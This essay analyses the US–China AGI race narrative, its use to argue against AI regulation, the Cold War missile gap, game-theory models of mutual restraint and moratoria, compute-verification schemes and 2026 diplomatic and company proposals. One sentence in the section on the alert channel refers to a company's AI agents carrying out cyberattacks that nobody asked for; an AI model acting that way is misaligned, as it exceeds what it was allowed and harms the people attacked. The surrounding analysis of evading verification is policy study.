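The best-known American proposal for an AGI race came on 19 November 2024, eight months before RAND published its eight futures. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations that day. In the first, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted the Pentagon to help give the project national priority. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpassed anything China had created.

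The Commission can only advise, so its report did not start a programme. But the proposal shows that an official body had adopted the race assumption before the main scenario sets appeared. In Two Moonshots, RAND's players had to respond to a Chinese programme resembling the one the Commission had publicly recommended the year before. Chinese officials running a similar exercise could use the American proposal as their opening crisis.

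### How the idea spread in Washington

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. Technology companies soon cited Chinese competition when asking for lighter regulation, and defence companies cited it when asking for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Lobbying did not necessarily cause the increase, since AI was improving quickly and any large military would have wanted more of it.

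Transformer argues that the prospect of AGI partly drove the Biden administration's export controls on advanced chips. This is hard to judge because the administration introduced the controls in October 2022 and, by Transformer's account, senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared the following month. The belief that AGI would be decisive may therefore better explain why officials later tightened the controls than why they introduced them.

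One idea is easier to follow. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Amodei credited the idea to a RAND draft. A think tank's analysis had thus entered the public argument of a company that was also lobbying for export controls. (The entente in Two Moonshots is a different idea, an understanding with China.)

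Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses scenarios to support the same cause. Anthropic says the paper outlines "what's required to ensure America stays ahead". This at least makes the intended conclusion clearer than it is in a scenario set that claims only to explore possible futures.

Under President Trump, talk of a race continued, but the goal changed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That definition supported selling more American chips abroad, whereas the idea of a race to AGI had supported keeping chips from China. The table, which draws on Transformer's history, shows the range of policies people have defended by pointing to China.

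| Year | Who invoked competition with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Fewer restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of a Californian bill requiring safety tests |
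| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data |
| 2025 | Meta, through the American Edge Project | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

The same race scenario can support opposite policies on chips, so belief in a race doesn't determine what a government does. It may have more influence on which policies a government stops considering, because few politicians want to defend a measure that opponents can describe as helping China.

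Transformer discloses that its article draws on a paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the race idea. It also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded RAND and other groups that Transformer describes as shaping Biden's policy. The article's account is good evidence of who promoted the race idea and what they asked for, but weaker evidence that officials would have acted differently without it.

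### The race as an argument against regulation

The effect on policy is easiest to see in arguments about regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes the race as central to the Trump administration's case for deregulation. Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

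In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". In its strongest form, it holds that every month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that going faster will make the country safer overall.

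Abiri rejects all three, with varying success. To show that leads don't last, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, but such percentages are hard to interpret. Arbel and Tokson give a better example. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A government that drops safety rules to reach a breakthrough sooner may therefore cause its rival to reach it sooner too.

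Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. Carmakers that had to meet emissions standards could sell cleaner cars, whereas a developer that has to test its AI for dangerous behaviour might gain customers' trust or might be delayed two months without any such benefit.

The third assumption is the weakest, because it treats all rules alike. Suppose each month of lead is worth 5 units and a serious AI accident would do 1,000 units of harm. A one-month test that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point gives up 5 units of lead and prevents 10 units of expected harm, so it is worth having even in a race. A six-month licensing procedure that achieves the same reduction gives up 30 units and is not worth having. If a month of lead were worth 20 units, neither would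 be worthwhile. A race can therefore justify rejecting a slow rule, but someone still has to do the calculation. Arbel and Tokson complain that talk of a race prevents this by presenting deregulation as a necessity instead of one option among several.

The argument that the US must beat China doesn't always succeed. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters had defended as important for beating China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. California's governor vetoed the safety-testing bill in 2024 after campaigners warned that it would help China, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. Nobody outside his office can know how much the warning influenced him.

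### The missile gap

The United States has acted on a mistaken belief about a rival's progress before. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A month later, a panel of outside experts known as the Gaither Committee warned President Eisenhower that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack, and recommended increasing the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. By 1958, official estimates allowed that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 such missiles by the early 1960s.

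Analysts knew little about actual Soviet missile production, so they estimated how many missiles the factories could make. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these estimates by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes found little sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and President Eisenhower could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Senator John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election campaign.

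The missile gap turned out to favour the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no Soviet lead. In September, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. By then, Kennedy had already asked Congress to fund more missile submarines and to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967, McNamara acknowledged that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

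The American build-up continued even after officials learned that the Soviet threat had been exaggerated, because the new programmes had contractors, budgets and supporters in Congress. The Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the actual American lead, and later built a huge arsenal. The exaggeration had therefore helped to produce a real Soviet threat, and critics fear that a false report of a Chinese AGI programme could have a similar effect.

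But the precedent has limits. Eisenhower had approved the main American missile programmes before anyone could know how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and the Soviet Union was a hostile rival that wanted more missiles. The mistaken belief made an existing arms race larger and faster. A mistake about China might also take longer to correct, because AI is harder to count than missiles.

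### Competition without the scenarios

The main objection to blaming scenarios is that the competition came first. NIPP (2026), published by an American security think tank, argues that great powers will need their own advanced AI for economic and military reasons. It predicts that regulation, especially of the kind China has proposed, will do little to reduce the rivalry and will hurt the United States more. A government that accepts this argument would want better AI than China's even without scenarios about AGI.

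AI companies don't need a race scenario to compete either. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how it was made. These companies would compete for customers, researchers and investors even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson accept that without the idea of a race, commercial pressure would continue and development would not stall. But they think developers would spend more time on testing, if only to avoid being sued, and would lose a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

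If they are right, race scenarios have the most influence on government decisions, such as whether to require safety tests, take over a company's project in secret, or plan an attack on a rival's data centres. Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage could change these decisions even if it didn't affect how hard the companies compete.

Governments can also negotiate while talking about a race. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that AI was a topic again when Xi Jinping visited the White House that September. Transformer cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the two countries were considering official talks led by Scott Bessent. It also quotes a post in which Bessent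 said the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard.

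## Whether rivals could keep to mutual restraint

American and Chinese leaders can promise each other restraint on AI, but the promise will last only if each government does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple game to work out when that would be true.

### When each country would race

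Two countries choose between developing AGI at a careful pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. Neither knows what the other has chosen. The result depends on four numbers:

- *A* is what a country gains if it builds AGI first.
- *B* is what it gains if its rival is first and it can only adopt the rival's technology.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country still finishes first against an accelerating one. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
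- *c* is the harm from a hurried AGI, such as loss of control or a war. If either country accelerates, both bear this cost in full.

The table shows what a country can expect from each combination.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **It accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

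If the rival is careful, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*, which is the bottom entry minus the top one. It accelerates only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If the rival accelerates, the gain is the same, but *c* appears in both entries because the rival has already caused the danger. The country is therefore always better off accelerating in response.

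If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 60 = 18. The next table gives a country's expected score when the risk penalty is below 18 and when it is above 18.

| Outcome for a country | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Only it accelerates | 78 | 58 |
| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 42 | 22 |

With a risk cost (*c*) of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 60 instead of the 70 it would get if both were careful. With a risk cost of 30, they are in a trust dilemma, and a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 18/*c*, or 60 percent. When *c* is 10, the threshold is 180 percent, so even certainty that the rival will be careful is not enough. Inspections and reassurance can therefore make an agreement work only if both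 governments already think a hurried AGI is dangerous enough.

### What the model takes for granted

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country builds AGI. This makes coming second look worse than it might be. If a fast follower could build its own AGI a few months later and *B* rose to 80, the threshold would fall from 18 to 6, and a risk cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. The assumption also means that somebody always builds AGI, so the model can represent two countries agreeing to take their time, but not a treaty that bans AGI.

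The model also assumes that a second hurried programme adds no danger, and that both countries incur *c* even if the careful one finishes first with its safer AGI. Matching a rival's haste therefore seems to have no downside. If the second programme added more than 18 units of further harm, a country would do better to stay careful even against a rival that was accelerating. Abraham and colleagues mention this as a possible extension.

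They also give both countries the same beliefs. If Washington put the risk cost at 10 and Beijing put it at 30, Washington would accelerate. Beijing would expect this and accelerate too, so one government's alarm about AI is not enough for mutual restraint.

### Repeated play and the chance of getting caught

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so they can punish a rival that cheats. In many repeated games, players cooperate because anyone who cheats today will suffer for it later. AGI weakens the threat of punishment because a country that cheats and reaches AGI first has already gained what it cheated for.

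In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. In one version, both countries develop AI carefully until one cheats, and then both accelerate permanently. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and if careful development earns higher returns than racing before AGI arrives.

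In the example with a risk cost of 10, ignoring the returns from ordinary AI, a country that cheats this year can expect 78 instead of 70 if AGI arrives this year, a gain of 8. If AGI doesn't arrive, its rival finds out and both race from then on, so the cheater can expect 60 instead of 70, a loss of 10. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives this year is above 10/18, or about 56 percent. Two countries that would certainly race if they chose only once could therefore hold back for years.

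But the chance of AGI arriving would presumably rise as the technology improved. Suppose both governments knew that this chance would pass 56 percent in 2032. They would expect to race that year whatever happened before, so the threat of a later race would no longer deter cheating in 2031. Expecting cheating in 2031 would then remove the deterrent in 2030, and so on back to the start of the agreement. The agreement would be easier to sustain if neither government knew which year would be its last.

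The example also assumes that the rival always discovers cheating within a year. Suppose instead that inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat each year, and that an undetected cheat keeps cheating. If *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, restraint holds as long as the yearly chance of detection is above 0.8*q*/(1 − *q*).

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Chance of detection needed each year |
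|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 30 percent | 34 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent |

With these numbers, fairly poor inspections would be enough while AGI was distant, but they would have to be very good once it was close, which favours an early agreement. The calculation assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country, although a false alarm could set off the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

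### Mutual sabotage or a moratorium

Two game-theory papers from 2026 reach very different results. In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated play can help rivals keep to mutual restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable.

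By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead both countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, so what produces the result deserves a close look.

In the game, each state either races or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. An uncontrolled superintelligence is a disaster worth −*C* to both states. If *C* is 1, disaster is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

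For two equally capable states and little uncertainty about who would win, their equations give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

More uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because racing is less likely to decide who wins. When Roussel and colleagues double their uncertainty parameter, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses has a 68 percent chance of winning, down from 82 percent, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

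Mutual restraint is harder to reach when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states followed the same policy. Under the same equations, with little uncertainty, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* is about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses alone, and its chance of winning drops to 62 percent. This partly supports Dario Amodei's view that a country with a lead can give up some of it for safety, but also suggests that the country behind may not slow down in return.

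Root differs from Roussel and colleagues mainly over whether a dangerous AI would harm the country that built it. Roussel and colleagues include that harm in their game from the start, and it can be worse than losing to a rival. Root adds it only at the end, as accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI, and then Root too finds that cooperation could become possible. The three papers agree that rivals who fear only each other have little reason to hold back, and that they have much more if they also fear the AI they are building.

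The moratorium result still depends on generous assumptions. A pause in the model removes all the danger, whereas a real one might reduce the chance of disaster only from 15 to 10 percent. The modeled pause is also temporary, since even when both states pause, one eventually builds superintelligence and wins. The model is therefore a better argument for taking as long as safety requires than for a lasting ban.

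Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and President Biden's order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order, and said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins."

### A promise not to attack

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes restraint that would not require the United States or China to slow down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others.

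Mazarr offers this as an alternative to MAIM, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he doubts that a state would know when to strike. He also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack, so the threat might encourage countries to hurry.

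He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan therefore includes better intelligence about AI programmes, continued American investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, as in Rideout. Resilience is a sensible answer to a game that rewards sabotage, because it reduces the reward. The intelligence work could cause trouble, though, because a spy who maps a rival's data centres to follow its progress is also compiling a list of targets.

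The plan depends on superintelligence arriving through "a thousand incremental steps", and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power over the other. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic makes a gradual arrival less certain, and a country that suddenly expected permanent defeat might break its promise not to attack. Even so, that promise is probably easier to obtain than a limit on AI development, because both countries could make it and still try to win.

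### What inspectors could check

Limits on AI itself would need much more verification. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so a country could hide weapons work inside a commercial project. AI is also part of so many military and economic systems that inspectors thorough enough to tell the difference would learn valuable secrets. Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which enforces the treaty in CFG's Licensed utopia.

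Governments could keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI by requiring weapons to use special hardware, separate networks or a technical watermark. Policy choices have created such differences before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Observers could tell the two apart once both countries put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads.

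Vaynman and Volpe expect a small "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to work better than a universal treaty. Companies might join to sell to governments at higher prices, to avoid exclusion from valuable markets, or to get public help with the cost of compliance. Such a cartel could make it easier to limit drones or missiles that use AI. It would do less to limit a race to AGI, because a commercial model good at defending networks might also be able to attack them without visible changes. A country could also watermark most of its military AI but not the systems it most wanted to hide.

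The dead zone is less of an obstacle if a treaty limits how much computing power developers use, whatever they use it for. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so satellite images, power consumption and chip sales can help locate the data centres. Inspectors can then count the chips inside.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors could rerun randomly chosen stretches and see whether the results match. If 5 percent of the recorded stretches were false and inspectors reran 50, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch. Other proposals would have the chips themselves report their location or use, but this works only if nobody can tamper with the chips.

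Rerunning a training record doesn't help if the forbidden training happens in a secret data centre. A fixed cap on computing power also becomes less strict as developers learn to build better models with fewer chips. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues still listed the lack of verification mechanisms as one practical obstacle to a moratorium. Imperfect checks could still be useful, since a 9 percent annual chance of detection was enough in the example where AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year.

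### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy in 2026 has so far produced ways to talk about AI, but no limits that inspectors could check. After the leaders' talks in Beijing in May, Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include export controls on chips.

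Later that week, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up the AI safety channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the title doesn't mean that the talks are about machines that far outperform people. Beijing seems to value the talks, which it called an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

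US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow AI development.

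The alert channel is also vague. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. For instance, it is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if a company's agents again carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A government might also keep quiet about an accident that revealed how advanced its AI was.

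Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to verify, because even an officer who approves an AI's target every ten seconds would count as involved.

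BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is broader than what Bessent described, and BigGo is a news aggregator, so the claim needs better confirmation. The article also reports that the United States tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new restrictions will test the improved relationship.

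An alert channel could bring the two governments' estimates of *c* in Abraham and colleagues' game closer together, because both would hear about the same accidents. That would help, because their agreement about the danger matters as much as its size. But neither government would learn from the channel whether the other was developing AI carefully, and new chip restrictions give Beijing a reason to think that Washington is still trying to win.

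### What the companies have offered

American AI companies have gone further than either government. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

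Such an agreement needs a measure that rivals can't easily manipulate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also thinks a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They could then keep to the limit while their models became more dangerous.

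In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also slowed down on its own, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay shows that a leading developer will accept a small setback without waiting for its competitors, but not that it would give up a lead of several months.

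China is not a party to any of this, and it reacted angrily to Amodei's first essay in September, which called for a slowdown and for keeping advanced chips from China. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote a foreign ministry spokesperson who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and wanted all parties to work together on AI. They also report that China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on managing AI's risks. Beijing seems to object less to safety than to an arrangement designed to keep China behind.

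The payoffs in RAND's game show why it would be hard to get China to accept such an arrangement. If both countries were careful but the United States was certain to finish first, China would get 40. If both raced on equal terms, China could expect 70 − *c*, where *c* is the risk cost, so it would accept second place only if it put *c* above 30. If China thought it had only a 30 percent chance of winning the race, it could expect 58 − *c* and would accept second place once *c* was above 18. An agreement that also gave China a larger share of the benefits, and so raised *B*, could succeed even if China put the risk cost lower.
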